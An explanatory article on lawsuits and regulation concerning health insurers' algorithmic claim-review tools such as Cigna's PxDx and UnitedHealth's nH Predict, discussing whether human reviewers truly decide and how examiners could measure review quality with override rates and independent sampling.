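American health insurers face lawsuits over how much their human reviewers actually decide. One concerns Cigna, which used a program called PxDx to compare the code for a test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used it to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

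Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine procedures. However simple the program is, a doctor cannot read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the program in effect made the decisions. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit by Cigna customers go ahead. They argue that their plans promised a decision by a medical director.

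A lawsuit filed against UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023 concerns a more complicated model, nH Predict, which estimates how long an elderly patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the company ended payment when the predicted time was up, and that managers pressed employees to keep stays within 1% of the prediction. UnitedHealth says that the program only guides staff and that doctors make coverage decisions under Medicare rules.

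If the allegation about the target is true, the employees had expertise and information about the patient but weren't free to use them, and how quickly they read would have made no difference. In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law displaced them, but let those for breach of contract and of good faith proceed. UnitedHealth had told members in its documents that clinical staff and doctors would decide. Neither this ruling nor the one on Cigna decided whether the allegations were true.

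The UnitedHealth plaintiffs also claim that nH Predict has an error rate of 90%, because about nine in ten appeals against its refusals succeed. But they also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, if the model refused 100,000 patients, 200 would appeal and 180 would win. The success rate of appeals doesn't establish the overall error rate, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The other 99,800 refusals could include very few errors or a great many, so the small number of appeals isn't evidence that the model is accurate either.

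European courts have also treated decisions as automated despite formal human involvement. EU data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores but leaves lending decisions to banks. The court held that producing the score counts as an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. An insurer that buys a risk score and nearly always follows it could face the same argument.

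California has tried to specify what a real review must involve. Since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse care there as medically unnecessary, and that person must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances. A reviewer who merely signed the refusal would break this rule, but to enforce it, a regulator would need evidence of what the reviewer did.

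According to Legal 500, the NAIC's draft sets out three things to look for. The reviewer needs real authority to change a decision and enough experience to judge the tool. The insurer should be able to show that the process works, using measures such as how often reviewers override the model. The first two conditions closely match the issues in the health insurance disputes, where the reviewers were qualified doctors or clinical staff but may have lacked the time or freedom to disagree.

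Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret without knowing how often the model is wrong. Suppose reviewers reverse 0.5% of a model's refusals. They may be catching every wrong refusal if only 0.5% are wrong, but if 5% are wrong, they miss at least nine in ten. A high override rate isn't necessarily better, since the bail judges who often overrode their algorithm mostly made worse decisions.

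An examiner could tell the difference by randomly sampling 400 refusals and having independent experts decide each case without seeing the model's answer or the first reviewer's. An error rate of 0.5% would produce about 2 wrong refusals, and 5% about 20. The examiner could then check how many of the wrong refusals the first reviewer had caught.
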